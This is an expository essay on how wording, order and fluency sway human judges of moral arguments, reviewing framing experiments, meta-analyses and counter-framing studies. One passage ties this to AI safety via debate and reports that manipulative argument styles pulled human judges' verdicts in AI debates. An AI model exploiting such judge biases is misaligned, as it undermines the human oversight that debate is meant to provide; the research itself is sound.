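# Framing, order and fluency effects on human judges of moral arguments

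## What does it mean for presentation to decide a moral verdict?

A framing effect is a change in someone's judgment caused by how a case is described, while the facts stay the same. An order effect comes from the sequence in which people meet the examples or speakers, and a fluency effect comes from how easy a statement feels to read, understand or recall. Researchers have found framing effects in consumer choices, medical decisions and opinion polls. They are harder to deal with in moral questions, because there is usually nothing outside human judgment to check the answer against. Many of the experiments give people one description and no reply to it, whereas in courts and election campaigns a second speaker can attack the first one's presentation, imitate it or ignore it.

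Suppose a health service can afford either to keep buying a drug that ten patients need to stay alive or to start a screening programme that will save forty people nobody can yet identify. One advocate argues for the drug and another for the screening. The judge is the person who hears both arguments and must give a moral verdict for one of the two options.

Presentation decides a moral verdict when the judge would have gone the other way if only the wording, order or style had changed. Some of what the judge hears is a reason for one answer or the other, such as how solid the estimate of forty is, or whether the health service promised the ten patients that their treatment would continue. People weigh these reasons differently. Other features of the hearing have no bearing on the answer. The screening advocate can describe his option as forty of the fifty people living, and the drug's advocate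 can describe the same option as ten of the fifty dying. One of them speaks last, and one may have a photograph of a patient. It is not always clear which features are reasons, since the judge might learn from a photograph how bad the disease is.

### Testing verdicts without an answer key

*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) starts from the problem that people do not broadly agree on which moral claims are true. Researchers therefore cannot count correct moral judgments the way they could count how many readers name the culprit in a detective story. They can more easily find contradictions. If someone believes both that an act is wrong and that it is not wrong, an observer can know that one of those beliefs is false without knowing which.

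Demaree-Cotton calls a belief "determined by a frame" when changing only the frame would have produced a contrary belief. Demaree-Cotton's example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen and a lever would send it down a side track towards one. Petrinovich and O'Neill found in 1996 that more people agreed with pulling the lever when the wording was about saving the five than when it was about killing the one, although everybody knew in both cases that five would live and one would die. A person who calls the act wrong after reading the "kill" version is committed to calling it wrong in any equivalent version. Few people hold both beliefs at once, but if the same person would have approved of the act after reading the "save" version, she can be right under only one of the two wordings.

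This inconsistency test also gives a minimum error rate. If one judge in five would change their verdict with the wording, and each wording appears half the time, then half of those judges' verdicts are wrong, or one verdict in ten overall. The total error rate may be higher, because the test doesn't show whether the other judges are right.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) uses a similar example from hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés, each randomly assigned a white-sounding or African American-sounding name, and the name changed the chance of a response. Most people would agree that the name should not have decided who got a call, even though nobody knows which applicants deserved one.

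Moral judgments can contradict each other even when the wording stays the same. In *Moral preference reversals*, Sager and colleagues ran six studies with 719 people on dilemmas about killing one person to save others. When people rated the acts separately, they thought it worse to kill someone directly and save many than to kill someone indirectly and save a few. When they rated them side by side, the ranking reversed. So an advocate may be able to influence the verdict by getting the judge to look at one option alone or to compare two.

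Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A judge who thinks that people from her own town count double will give the same verdict under every wording and order, and she may be wrong every time. The test can also miss a change in confidence that doesn't reverse the verdict. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if framing mostly leaves people's moral views unchanged, we should still count its effect on how strongly they hold them. A judge who goes from nearly certain to barely leaning one way has not contradicted herself, but the next argument may change her verdict.

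Two wordings that seem equivalent may differ in meaning. A listener could take "forty will live" to mean "at least forty will live", in which case she has learned something from the wording and her change of mind is not an error. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) note this objection in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 109 articles, and answer that it has to be argued case by case. They say that contrary verdicts still show unreliability when the wordings are equivalent.

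Philosophers also disagree about how much unreliability is too much. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of McDonald's co-authors, has argued that framing effects leave moral intuitions in need of independent support. Demaree-Cotton replies that showing a frame can move people is not enough, because the frame must also be likely enough to determine what a person believes. Sinnott-Armstrong's own rough threshold for when a belief loses its justification is a 45% chance of error. McDonald and colleagues say that the tolerable rate depends on the stakes. That seems right, and it means that an effect small enough to accept in a philosophy seminar could still be too large in the case of the ten patients.

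### Valence framing and emphasis framing

*Valence framing* describes the same outcome in positive or negative terms, such as "forty live" or "ten die." The best-known valence framing experiment, the disease problem, contrasts lives saved with lives lost. *Emphasis framing* stresses one relevant consideration over another. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, where people's opinions can depend on whether a speaker presents the rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety.

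The inconsistency test fits valence framing well and emphasis framing badly. Druckman points out that if someone favours an economic programme when told it will bring 95% employment but opposes it when told it will bring 5% unemployment, no one can tell whether that person supports the programme. Someone who turns against the rally after hearing about public safety, however, may have decided that safety matters more, which is a reason to change her mind. The case for calling this an error is stronger if she already had both considerations in mind and only the speaker's emphasis moved her, but framing experiments do not usually establish that.

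Some cases are hard to place in either category. In an old American survey, 36% of people would let Communist newspaper reporters into the country, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into a Communist country. The question about Communist reporters was identical, so the difference looks like pure inconsistency. Druckman prefers to class it as emphasis framing, because the earlier question brings even-handedness to mind, and even-handedness is a reason to let the Communist reporters in.

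An opponent can answer emphasis framing by raising the consideration that the first speaker left out. With valence framing there is no missing fact to supply, so the opponent can only point to the wording or use different wording.

### What the experiments measure

Most experiments on moral framing use a *between-subjects* design, in which one group reads that forty will live, another reads that ten will die, and the researcher compares the groups. In a *within-subjects* design, the same person judges both versions. McDonald and colleagues found 86 between-subjects studies and only 19 articles with within-subjects results.

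That imbalance limits what anyone can conclude about individual judges. If 55 of 100 people back the drug under one wording and 45 of 100 under the other, Demaree-Cotton's method gives a 10% chance that the wording determined a given person's verdict. McDonald and colleagues object that this hides differences between people, and the arithmetic supports them, because 10% is only the minimum. Ten people might flip while ninety stay put, but the same totals would appear if 55 people flipped in one direction and 45 in the other, with the wording deciding every verdict. No one expects a result that extreme, but a between-subjects comparison cannot rule it out. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that between-subjects designs alone cannot accurately estimate the extent of framing effects. In within-subjects designs, however, a participant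 who notices the repeated case can make her answers match.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert results to *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If the groups average 60 and 55 on a 100-point scale of wrongness and the standard deviation is 25, d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For yes-or-no verdicts, a move from 50% to 60% support is a d of roughly 0.25, so a "small" effect can change a fair number of close decisions. Within-subjects studies usually divide by the standard deviation of the changes in people's answers instead, and McDonald and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of d directly.

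Published averages also tend to be too high because of *publication bias*. If ten laboratories test the same wording and journals print only the three that found a large gap, a reader who averages the printed results will overestimate the effect.

### What an opponent's reply can do

Suppose that 50% of judges would back the drug on the merits, and that its advocate's presentation raises this to 60% if nobody replies. The screening advocate then replies.

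The opponent might use *correction*, which makes the judges less sensitive to the presentation. He points out that "ten die" and "forty live" describe the same result, the judges see it, and support for the drug returns to 50%. After a real correction, support would stay near 50% even if the drug's advocate tried another wording of the same facts. Her skill at presentation would also make little difference, because a full correction would bring support back to 50% even if her wording had added fifteen points. The opponent's skill does matter, since a clumsy correction that removed only half of those fifteen points would leave support at 57% or 58%.

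Or he might say nothing about her wording and use a presentation of his own that lowers support by ten points, which brings it back to 50%. This is *offsetting*. On average it looks like correction, but the judges are as easy to move as before. Support would be 60% without his presentation and 40% without hers. If she wins over ten judges in a hundred and he wins over ten others, the total is right, but a fifth of the verdicts differ from what those judges would have said on the merits. Any difference in skill also changes the total. If her presentation is worth fifteen points and his is worth ten, the drug gets 55%. An experimenter who checks only whether the average went back to 50% cannot tell offsetting from correction. To do that, she has to hold the reply fixed, vary the presentation, and see whether verdicts still move.

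An advocate who only wants to win may have reason not to expose his opponent's trick. Suppose that exposing it makes judges immune to all wording of that kind, including his own, and that the explanation takes up speaking time worth three points to him. If both advocates use their ten-point presentations, he gets 50%. If he exposes hers, both presentations lose their force and he gets 47%. So he keeps quiet, and by the same reasoning so does she. In this situation the judges' weakness is *exploited by both sides*, meaning that each advocate shapes the case around it and neither gains by exposing it. The harm may go beyond the wrong verdicts, because presentation takes up time that could be spent on reasons.

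This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If exposing the trick discredited only her wording, he would get 57% and would certainly speak up. Unequal skill can also give the weaker presenter a motive to be honest. If her presentation adds fifteen points and his adds ten, he gets 45% by playing along and 47% by exposing the trick.

Finally, the weakness may favour one conclusion or one speaking position, however skilled the advocates are. This is a *built-in advantage*. If judges lean ten points towards whoever speaks last, and the drug's advocate speaks last, she gets 60% against an equally good opponent. The opponent can't copy this advantage, because only one person can speak last. The lean remains even when one advocate is better, so she gets 55% if her opponent's presentation is worth five points more than hers, and 65% if hers is worth five points more. A conclusion can also have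 a built-in advantage. The drug's advocate can point to ten patients with names and faces, while the screening advocate has no identifiable patients to show.

### Why the question has come up now

Much of the current interest comes from work on AI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue over a question before a human judge. Their central claim was that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A framing such as "ten will die" is not a lie, so the claim does not obviously cover it, and they also wondered whether argument would move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. Irving and Askell then considered how human biases would affect such debates. They thought a judge willing to adjust once someone reveals her bias might reach a less biased verdict, while a judge who enjoys hearing her bias confirmed might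 reach a worse one. In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found AI systems more persuasive than world championship debaters and more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations, although most of the change in attitudes had faded five to ten months later. The persuaders in those experiments had no opponent. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested debates with opposing sides, using detective puzzles with known culprits, and found that manipulative styles of argument still pulled human verdicts towards the side that used them.

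## How far does wording move moral verdicts?

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiment on valence framing in 1981. Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to combat it. One group read descriptions of the outcomes in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of deaths.

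| | Lives-saved wording | Deaths wording |
|---|---|---|
| Safe programme | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 400 people will die (22% chose this) |
| Gamble | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody (28%) | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die (78%) |

The safe programme is the same in both columns, because saving 200 people out of 600 leaves 400 to die. The gamble is also the same, and saves 200 people on average. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people avoid risk when thinking about gains and take risks when thinking about losses. People who read "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while people who read "die" tend to start from no deaths and count each victim as a loss. Researchers have replicated the result many times, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that even philosophical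 training does not seem to protect people from it.

### How many of those verdicts must be wrong?

The inconsistency test also gives a minimum error rate for the disease problem. If the safe programme is the right choice, 28% of the first group and 78% of the second chose wrongly, an average of 53%. If the gamble is right, 72% and 22% chose wrongly, an average of 47%, which is the minimum. In both cases the groups' error rates differ by 50 percentage points, the same as the gap in their support for the safe programme.

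Call the error rates under the two wordings e₁ and e₂. Neither can be negative, so their sum is at least as large as the difference between them. Dividing by two gives

(e₁ + e₂) / 2 ≥ |e₁ − e₂| / 2

So the average error rate is at least half the gap, or 25% here.

The minimum of 25% is lower than the two possible averages, 47% and 53%, because it doesn't assume that the same programme is right for everyone. Someone might think that the right amount of risk depends on values about which people can reasonably differ. The minimum would still hold, because at least fifty people in every hundred would have changed their choice with the wording, and half of those people's choices across the two wordings are wrong whatever each person's right answer is.

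The minimum error rate applies only where one option really is better. Since both programmes save 200 people on average, it is reasonable to think they are equally good, and a person who thinks so makes no mistake by picking either one. Andow also points out that framing effects alone could never show that moral judgments are wrong more than half the time, because even a person who always changes her verdict with the wording is right under one of the two wordings.

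### "Save" and "kill" in trolley cases

Unlike the disease problem, many moral choices don't involve a gamble. Petrinovich and O'Neill's "save" and "kill" wordings of the trolley problem, for example, described outcomes that were certain. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (1996), they reported that the wording "strongly influenced" people's answers. But they also wrote that across all their results, including those on the order of the dilemmas, the effects were not always large and did not always appear.

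A much larger study of the trolley dilemma, the preprint *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, had 1,040 participants and found no significant difference in choices between two frames. Equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too small to matter in practice, confirmed that the effect was very small. So it would be a mistake to treat the fifty-point gap in the disease problem as typical of how wording affects moral judgments.

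### The average across 146 experiments

McDonald and colleagues screened 3,613 articles for their meta-analysis and kept 109, which contained 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment had to describe a moral scenario once positively and once negatively, with the same expected outcome. The average effect in the between-subjects experiments was d = 0.50 (95% CI 0.44 to 0.57).

McDonald and colleagues then looked for signs of publication bias. If journals published everything, small studies would scatter evenly around the average, but small studies with weak effects were scarce, and suspiciously many results lay right along the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers suspect that editors rejected weaker results, or that researchers adjusted their analyses until the results crossed the threshold. To correct for this, they used trim and fill, which adds imaginary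 studies until the scatter is symmetrical. It added 93 studies, and the average dropped to 0.22, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.28.

That interval is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the correction. Trim and fill assumes the lopsided scatter comes from missing studies. If some small studies found large effects for another reason, such as a more striking scenario, the method lowers the estimate too far. It seems safest to treat 0.22 as a rough estimate and 0.50 as probably too high.

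The effect hardly changed with the type of participant. Before any correction for bias, it was 0.52 for students and 0.46 for others, a difference that chance could explain. Online and in-person experiments both gave 0.50. Scenarios with lives at risk averaged 0.51 and the rest 0.43. That difference was not significant either, although only 25 results came from the second group.

The choice of scenario mattered more. The original disease problem averaged 0.55, significantly more than the 0.46 average for all other scenarios. Most of those other scenarios were the disease problem with a new catastrophe or a different number of lives, and these modified versions averaged 0.53. Only 36 of the 243 results came from anything else, so the evidence for valence framing in moral judgment is mostly about the disease problem and its variants. McDonald and colleagues do not give a separate average for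 those 36 results, but a rough calculation that ignores differences in study size puts it just under 0.3, before any correction for publication bias.

Most of the experiments also offered one safe option and one risky one, so McDonald and colleagues could not test whether the effect depends on risk, as it might if Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is right. A dispute about euthanasia or the treatment of animals may not involve a risky option, so an advocate can infer little from the average effect about how far her wording will move people's verdicts.

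Even among the published experiments, the effects varied widely. The spread between studies that McDonald and colleagues report corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the true effects follow a normal curve around 0.50, 95% of them lie between roughly −0.1 and 1.1. So some wordings may have no effect while others have a large one.

### From effect sizes to votes

To turn d into votes, assume that opinions vary along a scale and that people vote yes above some point on it. If opinions follow a logistic curve, which looks much like a normal curve, the change in the log odds of a yes vote is

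change in log odds = d × π / √3 ≈ 1.81 × d

If a pool of judges splits 50–50 under one wording, it splits about 60–40 under the other at d = 0.22 and about 71–29 at d = 0.50. (A normal curve gives 59% and 69% for the larger share.) By the minimum-error rule, these shifts of about 10 and 21 percentage points mean that at least 5% and 10% of verdicts, respectively, are wrong.

Wording changes fewer verdicts when most judges already agree than when they are closely split. If 90% support an option under one wording, the same two effect sizes raise support only to about 93% and 96%.

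A majority vote can magnify the effect of wording in a close case. Suppose the eleven members of a panel vote independently, and each is equally likely to vote for either side. Each side then wins half the time. If a new wording gives each member a 60% chance of voting for one side, that side wins about 75% of the time. With 101 members, it wins about 98% of the time. Adding judges usually averages out individual errors, but not an effect that shifts every judge in the same direction.

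By the same formula, Tversky and Kahneman's original result, the 72% and 22% that textbooks quote, has a d of about 1.2. That is more than twice the published average for the same problem and more than five times the corrected average across all scenarios.

### Do these effects make moral judgment unreliable?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without support from any other belief. Demaree-Cotton lays out his argument as follows. A judgment needs independent confirmation if we form it in circumstances where such judgments are unreliable and we ought to know this. Judgments are unreliable in circumstances where they are subject to framing effects. Many moral judgments are subject to framing effects, and we ought to know that too, so those judgments need confirmation. Sinnott-Armstrong also extends the argument to moral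 intuitions in general. Lecture notes titled *Framing Effects* quote his advice to assign them "a large probability of error" until there is a special reason to think a particular intuition is safer.

Demaree-Cotton objects to the second step because even eyesight is fallible, so perfect reliability is too much to ask. She applied her method of comparing groups to the published experiments. Across about thirty significant effects, the frame had on average a 20% chance of determining a person's verdict, which left an 80% chance that the person would have judged the same way under the other frame. She thinks that is reliable enough for at least provisional justification. She suggests that people may overrate the danger because they see that two frames can produce opposite verdicts and conclude that judgment is only 50% reliable, which would follow only if everyone changed their verdict.

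She also expects everyday moral judgments to do better than 80%, because studies outside morality found weaker framing effects on strongly held attitudes, such as views on abortion. Moral experiments, by contrast, use strange dilemmas that few people have settled opinions about. She says the prediction still needs testing. Even if she is right, it would be less reassuring about formal debates between two advocates, which people tend to arrange when the answer isn't obvious.

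McDonald and colleagues reject her inference. They object that group differences hide how many individuals change, and that she left out many published studies. They also wrongly describe her survey as mainly about valence framing. She excluded both the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's trolley cases because, she argues, choosing a course of action differs from judging whether it is morally right. Nearly all the results she counted are order effects, and the few wording effects come from replacing a named character with "you". She suspects that this change is morally relevant, since people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about a stranger's.

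McDonald and colleagues had a similar rule against counting mere preferences, but they included 116 results from the original disease problem, which asks people which programme they "favor". For the purposes of a debate, including these results is probably more useful than excluding them, because a judge with two options has to pick one.

The two sides' numbers are closer than their conclusions suggest. By Demaree-Cotton's method, the meta-analysis's d = 0.50 would leave about 79% of verdicts unchanged in an evenly split pool, almost exactly her figure, and d = 0.22 would leave about 90%. McDonald and colleagues say their evidence shows moral judgment to be less reliable than she suggests, but their averages don't show that. The two sides disagree over how many people change their verdicts in ways the averages don't show, and over how much error is tolerable.

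The 80% and 90% figures measure consistency, which is different from reliability because people can be consistently wrong. Andow notes that Demaree-Cotton shifts from one to the other in her conclusion. He also thinks that a one-in-five chance of changing one's answer is a surprisingly large effect for something irrelevant, especially if framing is only one of many irrelevant influences. Demaree-Cotton considers a version of this worry in which three frames act independently and each has a 20% chance of determining a verdict. The chance that at least one of them does so would then be 49%. She knew of no research on how frames combine, and in 2021 McDonald and colleagues still described the question as open. The question matters here because an advocate can choose the wording, the emphasis and the examples in the same speech.

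Andow uses two people, John and Jane, to show why the strength of opinions matters. Both think that it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal entitlement and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels much more strongly about the first and Jane about the second, so they will probably design different benefits systems. A frame that altered only the strength of John's opinions could lead him to prefer Jane's system. Likewise, advocates usually argue about how much killing a person counts against an act, so it may not reassure us much that nearly everyone agrees, under any wording, that it does count.

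Demaree-Cotton seems right that framing effects do not discredit moral intuition in general. Sinnott-Armstrong's practical advice still seems sound for close cases, where a ten-point shift could decide the result and a judge loses little by asking for a reason beyond her first reaction.

### How many individuals change their verdict?

Demaree-Cotton distinguishes two ways a 20% average could arise. Everybody might have a 20% chance of following the frame on each occasion, or one person in five might follow it every time while everyone else ignores it. In the second case, choosing judges carefully could solve most of the problem. She suspects the truth is somewhere in between.

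Within-subjects experiments, which give the same people different wordings, are the natural way to find out how many people shift their judgments. McDonald and colleagues report an average effect of d = 0.67 for these experiments. If changes in people's ratings follow a normal curve, about three in four people moved in the expected direction, however slightly, and the rest moved the other way. We can't tell from this average how many went from approving to disapproving, and McDonald and colleagues corrected only the between-subjects experiments for publication bias. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of moral framing effect on the same people and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments, though not all, are unreliable.

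But people also change their verdicts when the wording stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then repeated them six to eight days later with only the characters' names changed. In a dilemma about a shark, 16% of people crossed from one side of the seven-point scale to the other, as did 20% in a dilemma about gas and 10% in the footbridge case, where someone must push a man in front of the trolley to stop it. Those who reversed in the shark and gas dilemmas moved by more than three points on average, so these weren't just small shifts around the midpoint.

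When a researcher shows people both wordings a week apart, some would have reversed their verdicts even if the wording had stayed the same. She needs a second group that reads the same wording both times to estimate how many. If 25% of the first group reverse and 15% of the second do, wording accounts for perhaps ten percentage points. Comparing separate groups that each read only one of the wordings avoids this problem, because random changes of mind go in both directions and mostly cancel out.

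In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then judged them again with a chance to correct their inconsistencies. Their first answers differed within 62% of the pairs, though even a one-point difference counted and the average difference was only about one point. In the second round, they made 46% of the inconsistent pairs fully consistent. About a third of all pairs were inconsistent both times.

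People who saw both cases on one screen fully resolved 52% of their inconsistencies, compared with 38% for people who saw them one after the other again. Showing people their earlier answers and asking whether they were consistent had no clear further effect. Some people recognised an inconsistency but left it in place, while others removed one without acknowledging it. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that participants in two British samples of 814 and 1,623 people recognised inconsistency more readily in other people's judgments than in their own.

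This suggests that an opponent would do better to present the two descriptions side by side than to accuse the judge of contradicting herself. However, the participants in these experiments did not hear advocates arguing opposite sides, so experiments on counter-framing are a better guide to what happens in a dispute.

The judge can also protect herself a little by noticing which choice the wording favoured. In the disease problem, 72 of every 100 people chose the safe programme after reading about lives saved. If the wording moves people in only one direction, 50 of those 72 (69%) would have chosen the gamble after reading about deaths, and the 28 who chose the gamble despite reading about lives saved would have chosen it under either wording. Demaree-Cotton makes this general point but thinks that people outside the laboratory rarely know which frame is influencing them. A judge in a debate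 is better placed because she knows which advocate chose the words.

### Do the two wordings really mean the same thing?

The psychologist David Mandel has objected that readers of the disease problem may add "at least" to the safe option's figure in each version, because that option mentions only some of the 600 people while the gamble covers them all. On that reading, the safe programme saves 200 or more people in one version and 200 or fewer in the other, while the gamble still averages 200. Someone who reads it this way and prefers the safe programme in the first version and the gamble in the second has made no mistake in reasoning.

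The instructions are some evidence against this reading, because they told participants to assume that the figures were the "exact scientific estimate" of the consequences. Some participants may have missed that or interpreted it loosely. The objection also applies poorly to trolley cases, where nobody doubts that five people live and one dies. McDonald and colleagues add that even where the objection holds, it changes how we should interpret an effect, not how large the effect is.

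A debate judge who read "200" as "at least 200" would believe that a programme might save more than 200 people when it will save exactly 200, and the advocate who chose the words would benefit from her false belief. The opponent could correct it simply by saying "exactly 200 will live and the other 400 will die". If the judge still leaned towards whichever description she heard first, Mandel's explanation would be incomplete.

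Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie raised a different objection in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006). A speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions can still convey information. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. Likewise, a patient whose doctor talks about the survival rate might reasonably suspect that the doctor favours the operation. The listener is then responding to evidence about what the speaker knows or recommends.

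That is a good defence of listeners in ordinary conversation. In an experiment the inference is wrong, because the researcher assigned the wording at random, but participants can't be expected to know that. The defence is weaker for a judge who knows that each advocate has to argue an assigned side. The drug's advocate would say "ten will die" whether or not she believed in the drug, so a judge who infers more from her wording than which side she is on is making a mistake.

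Kahneman went further than any of these critics. He wrote that in some cases people have no underlying preference for the frame to distort, and that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". If that were true of moral judgment in general, an opponent who exposed a slanted description couldn't restore the judge's original verdict, because there wouldn't be one. The judge would have to form a verdict from the reasons. According to *Framing Effects*, the evidence doesn't yet settle whether he is right.

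### The wording of the question

In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) tested whether the wording of the question also affects the judge's answer. They gave people fifteen moral scenarios and asked about them with one of four words: "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words aren't equivalent, since someone can think an act wrong without thinking that anyone should forbid it, or excuse a person for doing something wrong under pressure. Different answers therefore don't contradict each other, but an advocate who chooses the question may gain an advantage.

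A yes-or-no question is a cleaner test because the researcher can reverse it without changing the options. "Should she pull the lever?" and "Should she leave the lever alone?" offer the same choice, but "no" means inaction in the first and action in the second. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with language models on such questions. Both tended to prefer inaction, the models more strongly. In a preregistered study with 490 people, all the models except OpenAI's GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was worded, but people did not. This suggests that an advocate would gain little with a human judge by reversing the question.

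The models in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The result still matters for the study of human judges because some researchers have proposed replacing human participants with language models. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral answers. A researcher who tested an advocate's wording on such models could easily find framing effects that people don't show.

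## Does the opponent's wording undo the first?

*Counter-framing* means giving the judge the opposite description or emphasis after the first. James Druckman ran the best-known test of it with valence framing, in *Political Preference Formation* (2004). His 580 participants worked through the disease problem and three others, about jobs, crime and investment. Each problem had one option, here called the negative option, that people tend to choose after negative wording. In the disease problem, it is the gamble, which people tend to choose after reading about deaths.

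Druckman gave every participant either the positive or the negative wording, then varied what happened before they chose. The control group chose straight away. The counter-framing group first read the options again in the opposite wording. The remaining participants first discussed the problems, some in groups that had all read the same wording and others in mixed groups.

In the control group, the predicted chance that someone would mostly choose negative options was 0.47 after the negative wording and 0.12 after the positive wording. With counter-framing, the gap shrank from 0.35 to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Talking to people who had read the other wording also weakened the effect a good deal, but more of it remained in groups where everyone had read the same wording.

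The remaining 0.07 could still reflect a real effect. Two wordings and four conditions make eight groups, with about 72 participants in each if the groups were equal in size. A simple comparison between two such groups has a margin of error of about ±0.15. Druckman's model pools the four problems and is probably more precise, but this one result is not enough to conclude that no effect remained.

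Druckman starts from the idea that people often judge by whatever comes to mind most easily. A description in terms of deaths makes deaths easy to think about, and a judge with no reason to look further decides on that basis. A second description brings the survivors to mind as well. It also shows her that the first description was only one way to put it, which gives her a reason to slow down and compare the options themselves. If Druckman is right, the opponent has achieved correction, because the judge has become less sensitive to the wording.

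The averages don't prove that anyone thought harder, though. Everyone in the counter-framing group read both wordings, in one order or the other, so the wordings could simply have cancelled each other out and evened out the averages. To rule that out, both orders would have to end with the same reply, such as "forty will live and ten will die, however you put it".

Druckman's counter-frames came fairly close to such a reply, because they also spelled out the link between the two descriptions. Readers did not have to work out for themselves that 200 people saved out of 600 means 400 dead. This makes correction more plausible in his experiment, but it also limits what we can infer about debates, since an advocate who answers "forty will live" with "ten will die" gives the opposite wording but leaves the judge to make the connection.

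*Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* gives another reason why a full description might work better than an opposite one. In the disease problem, one version of the safe programme mentions only the people saved and the other mentions only the people who die. The researchers tested 81 variants of the problem on samples of 906 and 521 people. They found that the framing effect can grow, disappear or reverse depending on whether the options contain positive information, negative information or both, and they traced part of the usual effect to descriptions that do not match across the two versions. An opponent who says "200 will live and 400 will die" removes that mismatch.

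In Druckman's results, counter-framing moved choices towards the negative option whichever wording came first. If the two wordings had cancelled with equal force, both groups should have finished at about 0.30, halfway between 0.12 and 0.47. The groups did converge, but not on that midpoint. Nobody knows what people would choose without either wording, since every participant read at least one. Perhaps people who compare the options carefully prefer the negative one, or perhaps the negative wording keeps some of its force even after the reader has seen the positive one.

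### Why negative descriptions are hard to dislodge

Alison Ledgerwood and Amber Boydstun found evidence for the second possibility in *Sticky Prospects* (2014). Sparks and Ledgerwood (2017), in *When Good Is Stickier Than Bad*, trace the idea to research on functional fixedness, the difficulty of seeing a new use for something once you have labeled it. Someone who thinks of a box as a container for thumbtacks may not see that it could also serve as a shelf for a candle. Ledgerwood and Boydstun suspected that descriptions of options stick in the same way, and that negative ones stick harder.

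In one study, participants read about programmes with 600 lives at stake. Some read a description in terms of lives lost and then one in terms of lives saved, and others read them in the opposite order. Attitudes changed less when the wording went from negative to positive. Participants also took longer to convert a negative description into a positive one than the reverse, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the mental conversion itself.

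Boydstun, Ledgerwood and Sparks (2017), in *A Negativity Bias in Reframing Shapes Political Preferences Even in Partisan Contexts*, tested the same pattern in a preregistered experiment that analysed 1,212 people's answers. Participants read about a governor running for re-election in a state where budget cuts had threatened 10,000 jobs. Some read that 40% of the jobs had been saved under the governor, and others that 60% had been lost. They rated the governor against an unnamed opponent, then read the other description and rated them again. Among participants who did not know the candidates' parties, support fell by 19.96 points on a 100-point scale when the second description was negative and rose by 12.17 when it was positive. The difference was d = 0.40 (interval 0.14 to 0.66).

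These two numbers also show what happens on average to people who hear both sides. Since the researchers assigned the order at random, we can give each order equal weight:

(12.17 − 19.96) / 2 ≈ −3.9

Hearing the second description therefore lowered the governor's rating by about four points overall, whatever the starting ratings were. The drift in Druckman's experiment was in the same direction. The drop is small, and asking people for a second rating may have encouraged them to change their answer, but a reliable four-point drop would help a critic in close disputes.

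The sizes of the separate changes are more worrying than the average. Anyone who knows that 40% of the jobs survived can work out that 60% did not, so the second description contained no new facts, yet it moved ratings by 12 to 20 points. Readers who had recognised that the two descriptions were equivalent would have had no reason to change their ratings. Druckman spelled out the link between the descriptions, but Boydstun and colleagues introduced the second as "additional information" without explaining that it was equivalent. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the use of ratings instead of choices, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that rewording alone only pushes a judge's opinion back the other way, and that an opponent has to state the equivalence to correct her.

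Suppose people who read the positive description first rate the governor at 60, and people who read the negative one first give a rating of 40. (These starting points are invented.) Each group then reads the other description, and the first group's rating falls to 40 while the second's rises to 52. The negative description has completely cancelled the earlier praise, but the positive one has left the second group 8 points below where the first group started. Both groups have now read the same two descriptions, and their ratings still differ by 12 points.

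The gap between the two kinds of change stayed much the same whatever participants were told about the candidates' parties. Some learned that the governor belonged to their own party or to the other one, and others that both candidates came from the same party. When the candidates came from different parties, people strongly preferred a governor from their own, but the gap remained even when loyalty gave them a reason to dismiss bad news about the governor. It seems that a judge can strongly favour one candidate and still find a negative description hard to disregard.

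Boydstun and colleagues did not expect their result to hold for scenarios about possible gains, or for people over fifty, because the bias towards negative information changes with age. They also thought that bad news might hurt a well-known and well-liked incumbent less than a governor invented for an experiment.

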